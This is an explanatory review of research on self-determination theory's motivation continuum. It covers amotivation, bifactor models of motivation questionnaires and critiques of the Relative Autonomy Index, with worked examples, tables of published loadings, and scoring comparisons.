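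Howard and colleagues recommend keeping amotivation on the continuum, partly because of its place on their one-dimensional map, though they say the matter isn't settled. They also cite a study of employees' motivation profiles in which amotivation was the main feature for 13% to 27% of people. That is a good reason to measure amotivation, whether or not it belongs on the continuum.

Chatzisarantis and colleagues concluded that amotivation lies outside a strict simplex, and Sheldon and colleagues' path models give some support to that view. In the two samples of students who explained their choice of major, a model that linked only neighbouring types fitted poorly until the researchers added a direct negative link between amotivation and intrinsic motivation. This raised the comparative fit index from .898 to .925 in the American sample and from .881 to .935 in the Russian one. The link made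 little difference in the samples of students who explained why they went to class.

Results from the general autonomy questionnaire suggest that both sides may be partly right. Relative autonomy combines feeling that an action is one's own with feeling free of pressure, and the types at the low end of the continuum rank differently on the two. Of the six types, amotivation has the lowest correlation with self-congruence, the sense that one's actions fit who one is, in every sample. The average is −.28, against −.13 for external regulation. But amotivated students are no more susceptible to control than externally motivated students, with average correlations of .29 and .35. Shame also involves at least as much pressure as amotivation.

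The case for scoring amotivation separately is stronger in research on internalization. External regulation is the natural zero point there, because the person follows a rule without having adopted it. An amotivated person, who does not intend to follow the rule, may have rejected it or may doubt that they can do what it requires, and we cannot infer from either how much they have internalized it.

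### How many steps the questionnaires can separate

The theory names four types from external to integrated regulation. The questionnaires reliably separate three positions: external regulation, introjected regulation, and a third shared by identified and integrated regulation. Splitting introjected regulation into pride and shame would add a fourth, though most of the evidence for where those two belong on the continuum comes from students explaining their academic choices. Even among students, when Americans explained why they went to class, shame was closer to identified than to external regulation, so the fourth position is less certain than the other three.

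## A general factor alongside the separate types

The tests so far have mostly compared a single dimension with several separate types. But people's answers might reflect both something all the types share and something particular to each, which a *bifactor model* allows for. Since 2015, researchers have used these models to look for a general factor of self-determination, and have usually found one that roughly follows the predicted order. It is harder to say what that factor measures, or whether it adds anything to what the correlations already show.

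### How a bifactor model divides an answer

Holzinger and Swineford introduced bifactor models in 1937, and intelligence researchers have long used them to separate general ability from particular skills. For a motivation questionnaire, the model divides each answer into three parts:

answer = (*g* × general factor) + (*s* × specific factor) + error

Every item on the questionnaire loads on the general factor, while only items of the same type share a specific factor. The loadings *g* and *s* can differ from item to item. The model requires all the factors to be uncorrelated, so the specific factors explain only what the general factor does not.

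Suppose two intrinsic items each have a general loading of .7 and a specific loading of .5. The general factor accounts for .7² = 49% of the variance in each item, the specific factor accounts for .5² = 25%, and error accounts for the remaining 26%. The two items correlate at .49 + .25 = .74. An external item with a general loading of .1 correlates with either of them at only .7 × .1 = .07, because it shares only the general factor with them.

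A specific factor therefore differs from the type it is named after. The specific intrinsic factor measures how much more or less someone enjoys an activity than we would expect from their general level.

In the plain bifactor model, items of different types share only the general factor, so the correlation between two such items is the product of their general loadings. Correlations between types must therefore satisfy Spearman's tetrad rule, as they must in a single-factor model. The pooled correlations violate this rule badly, so we should expect the plain bifactor model to fit poorly.

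Litalien, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of a continuum structure of academic self-determination*, analysed the Academic Motivation Scale in 547 undergraduates and 571 graduate students. The plain bifactor model had comparative fit indices of .890 and .889, lower than those of a model with correlated types and no general factor (.931 and .925). Howard, Gagné and colleagues (2018), in *Using Bifactor Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling to Test for a Continuum Structure*, also rejected the plain bifactor model after fitting it to the answers of 1,124 Canadian employees.

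Both teams then loosened the model with *exploratory structural equation modelling*, which lets every item load on the other types' factors (*cross-loadings*) as well as its own. Cross-loadings are allowed because few items measure only one type, but a statistical routine keeps them as close to zero as the data allow. According to Litalien and colleagues, simulations show that forcing even small cross-loadings to zero distorts the estimated correlations between factors, while allowing them when none exist does not. With cross-loadings, the fit indices of the students' bifactor models rose to .985 and .975.

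Cross-loadings explain much of the correlation between items of different types. Among the undergraduates, identified and external regulation correlated .70 in the model without a general factor. This correlation and the subscales' reliabilities imply that an identified item and an external item should correlate about .37. Their general loadings were at most .49 and .33, so the general factor accounts for no more than .16 of that, and the rest has to come through cross-loadings. Litalien and colleagues plausibly suggest that these arise because both sets of items mention future jobs. One external reason for studying is "in order to have a better salary later on", and one identified reason is to enter the job market in a field the student likes.

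### The order of the general loadings

If the general factor is the continuum, its loadings should fall in order from intrinsic motivation to amotivation. The traditional idea of *relative* autonomy also implies that external and introjected items should have negative loadings, because pressure counts against autonomy.

The first study did not find the continuum's order. Gunnell and Gaudreau (2015), in *Testing a bi-factor model to disentangle general and specific factors of motivation*, fitted a plain bifactor model to 186 university students' reasons for exercising. Howard, Gagné and Morin (2020), in *Putting the Pieces Together*, report that the general factor seemed to reflect the students' overall amount of motivation of every kind. Although it did not measure autonomy, it strongly predicted physical activity and progress towards goals.

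Later studies had larger samples and allowed cross-loadings. In *Factor Structure, Criterion-Related Validity, and Longitudinal Measurement Invariance*, Stenling, Martin and Hargreaves (2023) asked 1,447 middle-aged New Zealand women why they ate the way they did. The table gives the lowest and highest loadings on the general factor for each type.

| Type | Employees (1,124) | Undergraduates (547) | Graduate students (571) | Women, on eating (1,447) |
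|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | .71 to .75 | .47 to .83 | .48 to .79 | .78 to .85 |
| Integrated | — | — | — | .68 to .83 |
| Identified | .56 to .79 | .37 to .49 | .28 to .42 | .54 to .80 |
| Introjected | .26 to .61 | .38 to .60 | .28 to .55 | .09 to .36 |
| External | −.07 to .25 | .13 to .33 | .05 to .28 | −.10 to .25 |
| Amotivation | −.35 to −.30 | −.40 to −.31 | −.22 to −.09 | −.25 to −.18 |

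The broad order is right in all four samples, but among students, introjected items load at least as strongly as identified ones. The introjected items on this questionnaire are mostly about proving oneself ("To prove to myself that I am capable of completing my college degree"), which overlaps with the intrinsic pleasure of accomplishing something.

Introjected loadings are positive everywhere, external loadings are near zero or slightly positive, and only amotivation loadings are clearly negative. These signs don't match what relative autonomy implies. Howard and colleagues concluded from the employee data that the factor measures the *quantity* of self-determined motivation, and suggested revising the continuum accordingly. Stenling and colleagues interpreted their factor the same way.

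The roofer who loves rigging ropes but fears the foreman falls in the middle on a scale of relative autonomy. On a scale of quantity, her enjoyment puts her near the top and her fear shows up on the specific external factor, so describing her still takes more than one score.

### What the specific factors predict

The specific factors add a good deal to predictions of how people fare, so the general factor does not capture everything important. The table shows the percentage of variance in each outcome that the models explained with the general factor alone and with the specific factors included.

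| Outcome | Sample | General factor only | With specific factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment to the employer | Employees | 38% | 42% |
| Continuance commitment | Employees | 0% | 14% |
| Vitality | Undergraduates | 5% | 13% |
| Ill-being | Undergraduates | 2% | 21% |
| Academic achievement | Graduate students | 1% | 10% |
| Intention to drop out | Graduate students | 10% | 50% |
| Satisfaction with studies | Graduate students | 17% | 37% |

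Continuance commitment means staying in a job because one would lose too much by leaving or has nowhere else to go. The general factor was unrelated to it, but employees who scored high on the specific factors for amotivation and for social pressure, such as wanting other people's approval, stayed for these reasons more often. A single autonomy score would not identify these employees.

These gains are too large to be due to chance. Extra predictors always explain a little more, but among 571 students, seven useless ones would add only about 1 percentage point. Some of the gains are still less interesting than they look. The large one for dropping out comes mainly from the specific amotivation factor, and agreeing that "I can't see why I go to university" is nearly the same as saying that you might leave.

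The general factor probably predicts grades, but only weakly. Litalien and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on graduate students' grades, while students who scored high on the specific factors for introjection, external regulation and amotivation had lower grades. But the general factor's estimated effect was .08 to .10, not far below the .12 to .15 that Bureau, Guay and colleagues (2023) found in three larger samples of pupils and students, where the confidence interval for the average effect was above zero.

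Specific factors can produce unexpected results because the model removes some of their content. In the eating study, women who scored higher on the specific identified factor ate slightly less fruit and vegetables and reported more binge eating. This factor contains only the part of valuing healthy food that is unrelated to enjoying it, which may be closer to worry about one's diet, so the result does not mean that valuing healthy food is bad for people.

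Sometimes a specific factor retains very little variance once the general factor is accounted for. Bureau and colleagues cite a study of police trainees in which loadings on the specific factor for identified regulation ranged from −.14 to .16 and averaged zero, so a researcher who used that factor to measure identified regulation would be interpreting noise.

### Why good fit proves little

Bifactor models with cross-loadings nearly always fit well, and they are flexible enough to fit data that arose in quite different ways. Their good fit is therefore weak support for the continuum, although its defenders have sometimes cited it as evidence.

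An exploratory bifactor model of seven types is mathematically the same as an ordinary exploratory factor analysis with eight factors. Such an analysis finds how many factors the correlations require, but not how strongly each item relates to each factor. Researchers settle that afterwards by choosing how to *rotate* the factors, and every rotation reproduces the correlations equally well. An excellent fit therefore shows that eight factors are enough for the 28 items, but not that one of them is general.

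In the eating study, Stenling and colleagues fitted one model with six correlated types and no general factor, and another with one general factor and five specific ones. The two models fit equally well, each with a chi-square of 632.129 on 147 degrees of freedom. When 803 of the women answered again five years later, both models had a chi-square of 536.659. More data from the same questionnaire could not make one model fit better than the other.

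For the students and employees, the bifactor model had one more factor than its rival, which can improve fit, but its advantage was small. Among employees, the comparative fit index rose by less than .01. Litalien and colleagues also report the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complexity heavily; lower values are better. In both student samples, it favoured the simplest model, with correlated types, no cross-loadings and no general factor (48,569 against 48,854 for undergraduates, and 49,599 against 49,903 for graduates). The Akaike criterion, which penalises complexity less, favoured the bifactor model.

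The method also allows more than one general factor. Luo and colleagues used two in their model of the Chinese exercise questionnaire, one for autonomous and one for controlled motivation. They chose two because the theory groups the types that way, not because a model with two had performed better than a model with one.

Defenders reply that researchers should choose a model based on theory and the loadings, with fit as a minimum requirement. *Exploratory bifactor analysis in sport, exercise, and performance psychology* recommends the method when a theory predicts one broad quality and several narrower ones, as self-determination theory does. In the employee study, cross-loadings shrank once the model included a general factor, which suggests that some of them had reflected the omitted factor. The rotation also does not force the general loadings into the predicted order, and those in Gunnell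 and Gaudreau's study did not follow it.

This is a fair defence of using the model. It also makes the case for the continuum depend entirely on the order of the loadings, so it matters how stable that order is.

### How much the general factor shifts

Bureau and colleagues call the general factor "volatile". It captures whatever the items in a particular study share, so adding or dropping a subscale can change its meaning. They mention an earlier study of school motivation that left out amotivation. All the remaining types loaded about equally on the general factor, and the researchers concluded that they had measured the amount of motivation, not its degree of self-determination.

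The mix of items matters too. The Academic Motivation Scale has three intrinsic subscales, which make up 12 of its 28 items, so anything common to all the items will lean towards intrinsic motivation. Bureau and colleagues used only one of the three, about the pleasure of learning, and the lead of intrinsic over identified items almost vanished (.62 against .56 on average). These are the average general loadings in their five samples, all from Quebec and all using the same questionnaire in French:

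| Type | College (839) | High school (941) | High school (1,405) | College (710) | University (1,779) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | .61 | .66 | .59 | .53 | .70 |
| Identified | .53 | .61 | .62 | .49 | .53 |
| Introjected | .46 | .61 | .56 | .55 | .14 |
| External | .25 | .33 | .30 | .35 | .10 |
| Amotivation | −.40 | −.33 | — | −.27 | −.44 |

Bureau and colleagues note one exception to the order, the larger high school sample, where identified items load more strongly than intrinsic ones. The smaller college sample is another, with introjected items loading highest. In the smaller high school sample, identified and introjected items tie, so the complete order appears in only two of the five samples. The loading for introjection varies the most, from .61 among high school pupils to .14 among university students, so a high score on the general factor includes a lot of pride or self-proving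 among the pupils and almost none among the university students.

A general factor can also reflect response habits. Some people tend to agree with questionnaire items whatever their content, which would raise the loadings of every type. This might partly explain why external loadings are near zero when relative autonomy implies that they should be negative.

Bureau and colleagues propose the *bifactor S − 1 model* to give the general factor a fixed meaning. S is the number of specific factors, and they remove the one for intrinsic motivation. Intrinsic items then load only on the general factor, apart from small cross-loadings. This anchors the general factor in the type of motivation that the theory treats as the model case of self-determination. It also avoids giving intrinsic motivation a specific factor unrelated to self-determination, which is an awkward feature of the ordinary model.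 Stenling and colleagues used the anchored version for the eating study and found that the same loadings fitted the women's answers five years apart.

Anchoring makes the general factor's meaning clearer, but the factor now represents intrinsic motivation. In the eating study, the average general-factor loadings for integrated, identified, introjected, external and amotivation items were .77, .67, .19, .04 and −.21. These closely match the correlations between intrinsic motivation and the same five types in the model with correlated types and no cross-loadings, which were .80, .81, .21, .02 and −.21.

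The predictions of grades lead to the same conclusion. Bureau and colleagues report that the anchored factor predicted grades better than the ordinary general factor, with an average weight of .21 against .14, but the anchored model as a whole explained no more of the variance (10.8% against 11.2%). In the ordinary model, the specific intrinsic factor had a weight of .16. Combining this with the general factor's .14, in proportion to the intrinsic items' loadings on the two factors, gives .21. The anchored factor predicts grades better because it combines the two parts of intrinsic motivation that the ordinary model separates.

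The anchored factor places intrinsic motivation at one end by design, so it cannot be used to test whether intrinsic motivation belongs there. It can still be used to test the order of the other types, and identified and introjected items remain hard to separate. Introjected items load higher than identified items in two of the five Quebec samples and equally in a third. Even with anchoring, the average loading of introjected items varies from .12 to .58.

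Perfectly ordered loadings would not establish the single-factor claim, and neither would a perfect line on a scaling map. If we anchor a general factor in intrinsic motivation at the invented firm from the first section and ignore measurement error, the loadings are 1 for intrinsic, .67 for identified, .33 for introjected and 0 for external. They descend in exact order, even though external regulation does not share the "general" factor at all. Ordered loadings are evidence for the order claim, which the correlations already supported.

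### Is the general factor autonomy?

The bifactor studies can also relate the general factor to other measures, which the correlations alone could not do. Litalien and colleagues asked graduate students how well university met three needs that the theory regards as basic: autonomy (for example, "I feel a freedom of action at university"), competence, and relatedness (connection to other people). When they considered all three together, only autonomy predicted the general factor, with a weight of .39, compared with .07 for competence and .02 for relatedness. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that the factor has to do with feeling free to choose.

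The results are less clear for employees, because the general factor accounted for as much of the variance in satisfaction of the need for relatedness as in satisfaction of the need for autonomy (15% each). At work, the factor may partly reflect liking one's job and the people there.

Chanal, Remolif and Paumier (2026) studied psychology students' motivation for their degree as a whole and for five of its courses. They modelled each type of motivation separately, so their "general" part is what a single type, such as intrinsic motivation, has in common across courses, rather than what all the types share. They compared nine structures, and the best for every type had a general part, a part for each course and a factor for item wording. The results supported the idea that autonomous motivation depends more on the course than controlled motivation does.

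They cite a 2015 study of elementary pupils in which the share of variance specific to particular school subjects was .64 for intrinsic motivation, .55 for identified regulation, .18 for introjected regulation and .08 for external regulation. This makes sense, because a pupil's enjoyment of maths depends on the subject itself, while parents who reward good marks probably reward them in every subject.

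These shares put the four types in the same order as the continuum. Loadings that fall from intrinsic to external might therefore reflect how closely a reason depends on the activity, as well as how freely chosen the action feels. The graduate students' answers about autonomy favour felt choice as the explanation, but no study here has tested the two explanations against each other. Researchers could do so by measuring felt choice and motivation across several courses, then checking whether felt choice or dependence on the activity better explains the general loadings.

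### The semi-radex

Howard, Gagné and Morin propose a structure meant to account for all of this. They start from two structures that Guttman described in addition to the simplex. In a *circumplex*, variables differ in kind but not in degree, and they form a circle with no first or last member. Verbal, numerical and spatial tests of equal difficulty might form one. A *radex* adds differences in degree, so the variables fill a disc. Each kind of test lies on its own spoke, and the tests on each spoke are ordered by complexity.

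Howard, Gagné and Morin arrange the types of motivation in a *semi-radex*, as slices of a half-disc with amotivation at one end of the arc and intrinsic motivation at the other. A full circle would make those two neighbours and would require every type to have an opposite, but introjection, for example, has none. Each person has a separate score on each slice and an overall place along the arc. Howard, Gagné and Morin drew partly on the half-circles found in scaling studies, and they recommend using a bifactor model to measure both the separate scores and the overall place.

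Howard, Gagné and Morin write that the theory never predicted that a person would be at a single point on the continuum, since people usually have several reasons for acting at once. On their account, a person's position was never meant to describe their motivation fully.

The semi-radex is weaker than Guttman's radex because it does not let degree vary separately from kind. In Guttman's disc, the two run in different directions, so an arithmetic test can become harder without becoming a vocabulary test. In the semi-radex, both run along the arc, so moving to a more autonomous position always means moving to a different type. Stated without the geometry, the proposal is that the types are distinct and ordered.

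The semi-radex would be wrong if one factor had explained all the answers, or if the types had shown no consistent order. But researchers had tested both possibilities before 2020, so neither was likely to refute the proposal. The proposal can also be revised to fit other evidence. Howard, Gagné and Morin say that if amotivation turned out not to belong on the continuum, one could remove it and keep the rest.

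Howard, Gagné and Morin take a similar approach to studies of motivation profiles, which group people with similar patterns of scores. A strict continuum predicts patterns with a single peak, so someone high on external regulation should be fairly high on introjected regulation and low on intrinsic motivation. They list eight studies that mostly found single peaks and six that found some other patterns, often in small groups of people. They take the single peaks as support for the continuum and the other patterns as a sign that the types are partly independent. Since the semi-radex includes both a continuum and partly independent types, neither result could have counted against it.

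Taking the half-circle literally would produce riskier predictions. If the types differed only in their angle on the arc, the correlation between any two would be the cosine of the angle between them. The ends of a half-circle point in opposite directions, so amotivation and intrinsic motivation would correlate −1, but their pooled correlation is −.477. Even if we allow an arc of any length and set each type's angle from its correlation with intrinsic motivation, external and introjected regulation should correlate .92, but their pooled correlation is .60. The types could still lie on an arc if each also has a component specific to it, as Howard, Gagné and Morin believe, but they do not say how large that component is.

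The semi-radex would be easier to test if it fixed the general loadings in advance. Researchers could estimate them in one sample, hold them constant, and see whether they fit the next. The loadings in the eating study passed a similar test over five years, but the same women answered the same questions each time. The introjected loadings in Quebec, which run from .14 to .61 on one questionnaire, suggest that the semi-radex would fail this test across different groups of students.

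## The Relative Autonomy Index as a single score

Bifactor models need large samples, and most researchers who wanted one score for autonomy have used simple arithmetic instead. The *Relative Autonomy Index* (RAI), which some call the self-determination index, combines a person's subscale scores like this:

RAI = (2 × intrinsic) + identified − introjected − (2 × external)

*A Review and Empirical Comparison of Motivation Scoring Methods* (Howard, Gagné and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to a 1989 study by Wendy Grolnick and Richard Ryan on parents and children's self-regulation at school. It ranks the formula among the most popular ways to score motivation questionnaires.

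The formula depends on more than the order of the types. Its weights are justified only if the spacing claim is true, and reporting one number per person is justified only if the position claim is true.

### Different people with the same score

These invented workers rated their reasons for working safely from 1 to 7:

| Worker | Intrinsic | Identified | Introjected | External | RAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
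| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| E | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Workers A, B and C all score 0, although A has no reason to work safely, B has every kind of reason, and C is the roofer who loves rigging ropes and fears the foreman. Workers D and E both score 8, although D cares about safety and would feel guilty about cutting corners, while E mostly enjoys the work.

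Such ties are common. The RAI runs from −18 to 18 on this scale. If all subscale scores were whole numbers, there would be 2,401 possible combinations, of which 147 give a score of 0 and 75 give a score of 8. Only −18 and 18 each come from a single combination.

An RAI of 0 also does not mark the point where someone stops feeling controlled, although *Using Cluster Analysis to Examine the Combinations of Motivation Regulations* (Ullrich-French and Cox, 2009) treats positive scores as relatively self-determined and negative scores as the opposite. The average ratings of Ryan and Connell's schoolchildren give an RAI of −0.54, even though the children endorsed identified reasons more than any others. Their score is negative partly because external reasons for schoolwork are easy to agree with and few children find homework fun. Milder external items, such as wanting a teacher's approval, could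 have moved the average without any change in the children. The RAI can still compare people who answered the same items.

Researchers change the formula to suit the types they measure. Some leave out the weights and subtract the two controlled scores from the two autonomous ones. Others add amotivation with a larger negative weight, as Bureau and colleagues note. If that weight is −3, the weights no longer add up to zero. Worker A would then score −3 and worker B, after also giving amotivation a 7, would score −21, so agreeing with every item would look like a severe lack of autonomy.

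Sheldon and colleagues avoid this problem by using six types, three with positive weights and three with negative ones. They add the pride side of introjection and subtract the shame side. A worker who rates pride 6 and shame 2 gains 4 points in their unweighted version. In the usual formula, which averages pride and shame into one introjected score, she loses 4 points for the same answers. Taking pride in one's work therefore counts as more autonomous in one index and less autonomous in the other, although both have the same name.

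### Does a person have one position?

Chemolli and Gagné rejected the RAI partly because it combines scores from several places on the continuum into one supposed position. They called it untenable to assume that "a person is situated in one location on the continuum", arguing that someone with strong reasons of several types has no single location.

One can defend the index as a measure of the overall balance of a worker's reasons rather than her location on the continuum. A worker with several reasons can still lean towards autonomy or control, just as a class has an average height even if no pupil is that tall. This is a reasonable defence of having some overall score, but the RAI also depends on how strong the reasons are. Workers F and G both have only intrinsic reasons, so their reasons lean equally far towards autonomy, but F scores 2 and G scores 12 because G's enjoyment is stronger.

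Sheldon and colleagues used the angles from their circumplex model to try to separate which way each student's reasons leaned from how strongly they leaned. In their four samples, the unweighted RAI correlated between .91 and .96 with direction, scored so that higher means more autonomous, and between .29 and .71 with strength. They suggest that the RAI may combine how autonomous people feel with how extreme their answers are.

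In pooled correlations from 486 samples, external regulation and intrinsic motivation, the two ends of the continuum, correlate −.093. If scores follow bell curves, roughly 24% of people are above average on both, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated. To describe these people, one needs at least the overall amount of their motivation as well as its balance between the two ends.

Studies of motivation profiles use cluster analysis or latent profile analysis to group people with similar scores. They test more directly whether each person has one position on the continuum. If so, each profile should have a single peak.

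Many profiles do have this shape. Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Students' motivational profiles in the physical education context*, studied 3,220 pupils to test the continuum, and their results were generally consistent with it. They also found that profiles based on the four types described the pupils in a more detailed and meaningful way than profiles based on two broader scores, for autonomous and controlled motivation. The largest of these studies therefore supports the order of the types within individual pupils, but it also gives a reason not to merge the types, and the RAI merges them even further than the two broader scores do.

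Other studies found some profiles that fitted the continuum and some that did not. Bechter, Dimmock and colleagues (2018) identified five profiles among 532 Australian pupils aged 12 to 16. Three fitted the continuum (highly autonomous, moderately autonomous and moderately controlled) and two did not. Ullrich-French and Cox also found five, among 386 American pupils in physical education. Two of these, "self-determined" (91 pupils) and "external" (59), correspond to positions on the continuum. They named the other three, "average", "motivated" and "low motivation", for how much motivation the pupils had. Those three groups contained 61% of the sample.

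The RAI works worst for groups with strong reasons of every type. Wormington, Corpus and Anderson (2012) found four profiles among students, including a "high quantity" group with similarly high levels of all types and a "good quality" group with mainly intrinsic reasons. These two groups reported the strongest academic performance and took part in the most extracurricular activities. The RAI would place the high-quantity students near the middle of the scale, because their controlled reasons cancel their autonomous ones. It would give a similar score to a student with few reasons of any kind.

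Profiles also have weaknesses as evidence. A flat, high profile may belong to someone with many strong reasons or to someone who agrees with whatever a questionnaire asks. The methods sort people into groups even when the differences between them are gradual, and a group's average profile can have a smooth peak when many of its members' profiles do not. But these problems can create smooth profiles as easily as irregular ones, so they don't justify keeping the claim that each person has a single position on the continuum. Many people's reasons cluster around one part of it, but too many people show another pattern for the claim to hold for everyone.

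### What subtraction does to measurement error

Howard and colleagues also object that the RAI is a difference score, and difference scores can be unreliable. When two scores have the same spread, the reliability of their difference is:

(average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

Suppose scores for autonomous and controlled motivation each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of .8, and correlate .6. Their difference has a reliability of (.8 − .6) / (1 − .6) = .5, so half of its variance is error. Subtraction removes much of what the two scores have in common, but their errors are unrelated and do not cancel. Each score has an error variance of .2, so the difference has an error variance of .4 out of a total variance of .8.

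Sheldon and colleagues reply that subtracting controlled from autonomous motivation is much like reverse-scoring an item. A calmness questionnaire might include "I am tense", and researchers would reverse those ratings, so that high becomes low and low becomes high, before adding them to the rest. Sheldon and colleagues see subtraction as a problem when the scores are largely unrelated, but not when they come from opposite sides of one continuum.

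Whether this reply works depends on the correlation between the two scores. If they correlate −.6 instead of .6, the reliability of the difference rises to (.8 + .6) / (1 + .6) = .875, which is higher than that of either score alone. If they are uncorrelated, the reliability of the difference is .8.

Real data are closer to these favourable cases. If each subscale has a reliability of .8 and the types correlate as they do in the pooled data, the RAI has a reliability of about .84. The same calculation gives about .80 with the average correlations for education and .87 with those for physical education. Sheldon and colleagues don't report the reliability of their own index, but their subscale figures imply .95 and .93 for the two samples who explained their choice of major, and .87 for the Russian students who explained why they went to class. For the American students who answered that question,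 whose correlations broke the predicted order, the implied reliability is only .76. Unreliability is one of the weaker objections to the RAI because the index is usually, though not always, reliable.

Even so, the comparison with reverse-scoring does not fit introjected regulation. Items on a good scale should correlate positively with each other after any reverse-scoring. In the pooled data, introjected regulation correlates .60 with identified regulation and .31 with intrinsic motivation, so reversing it makes both correlations negative. Introjected regulation is also almost unrelated (.01) to the rest of the index, which is twice intrinsic plus identified minus twice external. Someone developing an ordinary scale would drop such an item. Reversing external regulation makes more sense because it correlates slightly negatively with intrinsic motivation, but it also correlates positively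 with identified regulation.

Subtraction creates another problem, which reliable measurement doesn't remove. It treats a point of controlled motivation as doing exactly as much harm as a point of autonomous motivation does good. Suppose autonomous motivation correlates .5 with pupils' effort, and controlled motivation is unrelated to either. Autonomous motivation alone explains 25% of the variance in effort. If we subtract controlled motivation, the correlation falls to .35 and the explained variance to 12.5%, because half the variation in the new score comes from controlled motivation, which is unrelated to effort.

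This example is plausible. Bureau and colleagues note that controlled motivation usually predicts outcomes much less well than autonomous motivation, and Sheldon and colleagues found that autonomous motivation benefited well-being more than controlled motivation harmed it. If a researcher must summarise the subscales, Chemolli and Gagné suggest using profiles or polynomial regression, which includes each score, its square and the products of the scores. The researcher can then test whether the difference between two scores is what matters, instead of building that assumption into the measure.

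### Why the weights hardly matter

Howard and colleagues call the RAI's weights relatively arbitrary and say that no published evidence supports them. As earlier sections showed, the distances between types vary so much between groups and questionnaires that no fixed set of weights could match them all. However, this mismatch makes very little difference to the index.

Sheldon and colleagues compared an unweighted index of their six types with one that used weights of 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3. The two versions correlated between .97 and .99 with each other and predicted students' well-being about equally well:

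| Sample | Life satisfaction, unweighted | Life satisfaction, weighted | Negative feelings, unweighted | Negative feelings, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, choice of major | .19 | .19 | −.37 | −.36 |
| Russia, choice of major | .30 | .32 | −.23 | −.24 |
| US, going to class | .27 | .27 | −.29 | −.26 |
| Russia, going to class | .22 | .23 | −.29 | −.25 |

They recommend the unweighted version because it makes fewer assumptions. This is sensible, but the result isn't evidence that the types are equally spaced. Two sets of weights can rank people in nearly the same order even if both are wrong, because the subscales correlate and both sets give each subscale the same sign.

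Based on the pooled correlations, and assuming the four types have equal spreads, the usual RAI correlates .99 with intrinsic motivation minus external regulation. Leaving out introjected and identified regulation would therefore barely change how people rank. This is awkward for an index that is supposed to represent the whole continuum, because the shift from acting out of guilt to acting on personal values is central to internalization. Differences between people's RAI scores mostly reflect whether they enjoy an activity or do it under outside pressure, which is close to the simple contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation that the theory was meant to replace.

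### Ünlü's correction for mixed types

Ünlü (2016), in *Adjusting Potentially Confounded Scoring Protocols for Motivation Aggregation in Organismic Integration Theory*, makes a different objection to the formula. Organismic integration theory, the part of self-determination theory that deals with internalization, describes identified regulation as "somewhat internal" and introjected regulation as "somewhat external", so each is partly internal and partly external. The RAI nevertheless adds the whole identified score and subtracts the whole introjected score. Ünlü argues that the total may be impossible to interpret because it confounds the internal and external parts of each type.

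The correction has three steps.

1. Estimate how internal each middle type is. For identified regulation, find the share *p* between 0 and 1 that makes *p* × intrinsic + (1 − *p*) × external match people's identified scores as closely as possible. Do the same for introjected regulation.
2. Subtract 1 from every subscale score so that the lowest rating becomes 0. Add the intrinsic score to the internal shares of the identified and introjected scores, then divide by 3. This is the person's average internal motivation. Calculate average external motivation in the same way from the external score and the external shares.
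3. Subtract average external from average internal motivation.

Suppose the data show that identified regulation is 80% internal and introjected regulation 40%. Worker D, with ratings of 4, 7, 5 and 1, has an internal average of (3 + 4.8 + 1.6) / 3 = 3.13 and an external average of (0 + 1.2 + 2.4) / 3 = 1.2, so her adjusted score is 1.93. Worker E, with ratings of 7, 3, 3 and 3, gets 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6, so the two workers no longer tie.

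Ünlü's criticism is a little unfair, because the original formula does allow for mixtures in a way. If we set the internal shares at 75% for identified regulation and 25% for introjected regulation, the adjusted score is exactly one-sixth of the usual RAI, so using the usual weights is equivalent to assuming those shares. The useful part of Ünlü's proposal is estimating the shares from data instead of fixing them in advance.

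But estimating them may bring little benefit. With the shares in the example, the adjusted index would correlate .98 with the usual one in the pooled data. Identical ratings would also no longer cancel out, so worker B would score 0.8 while worker A still scored 0. Ünlü suggests comparing the two indices and reanalysing earlier studies to see whether their conclusions change, but the 2016 article does not report such a comparison.

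Identified and introjected regulation are not simply blends of the two ends of the continuum, which is a deeper problem for the index. In the pooled data, after correction for measurement error, the best combination of intrinsic motivation and external regulation accounts for about 79% of the variance in identified regulation but only 50% in introjected regulation. The other half of the variance in introjected regulation comes from something other than enjoyment or outside pressure, presumably guilt and pride. Ünlü also describes internalization as a path that can end in intrinsic motivation, but Ryan and Deci deny that it can.

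### Five scoring methods in six samples

Howard and colleagues asked how much information researchers lose by using the RAI. They analysed data from 621 Belgian workers, 210 Australian volunteers, about 940 Canadian high school pupils, 233 American university students who answered questions about exercise, 419 Greek pupils in physical education and 241 Canadian athletes. In each sample they scored the same answers in several ways and used the scores to predict outcomes such as burnout, grades, vitality and intention to stay.

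The methods were a single score, two scores for autonomous and controlled motivation, separate scores for every type (with or without cross-loadings), and a bifactor model. The table shows the average variance that each method explained. The last column shows the variance each method explained as a percentage of what separate scores without cross-loadings explained for the same outcome, averaged across outcomes.

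| Scoring method | Average variance explained | Compared with separate types |
|---|---|---|
| RAI | 13.4% | 67% |
| Autonomous and controlled scores | 14.3% | 75% |
| Separate types | 18.8% | 100% |
| Separate types with cross-loadings | 18.1% | 95% |
| Bifactor model with cross-loadings | 20.3% | 102% |

The bifactor model's lead in the middle column is misleading, because it produced no solution for the exercise and sport samples. Where it did, it explained about as much as separate scores. The RAI lost about a third of the predictive information, and its results were the least consistent. Among the Canadian pupils, it was one of the best predictors of grades but the worst predictor of engagement.

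The comparison gave the RAI an advantage it normally lacks. Researchers usually calculate it from simple averages, which contain measurement error, but Howard and colleagues used scores from a statistical model that partly controls for this error. They did so to make differences between the methods reflect lost information.

In another respect it favoured separate scores, because a regression with four to six predictors nearly always explains more than a regression with one, even if the extra predictors are useless. At the lowest, separate scores explained 1.5% of the variance in exercise. With 233 students, four useless predictors would explain about 1.7% by chance, so the RAI cannot have missed anything important there.

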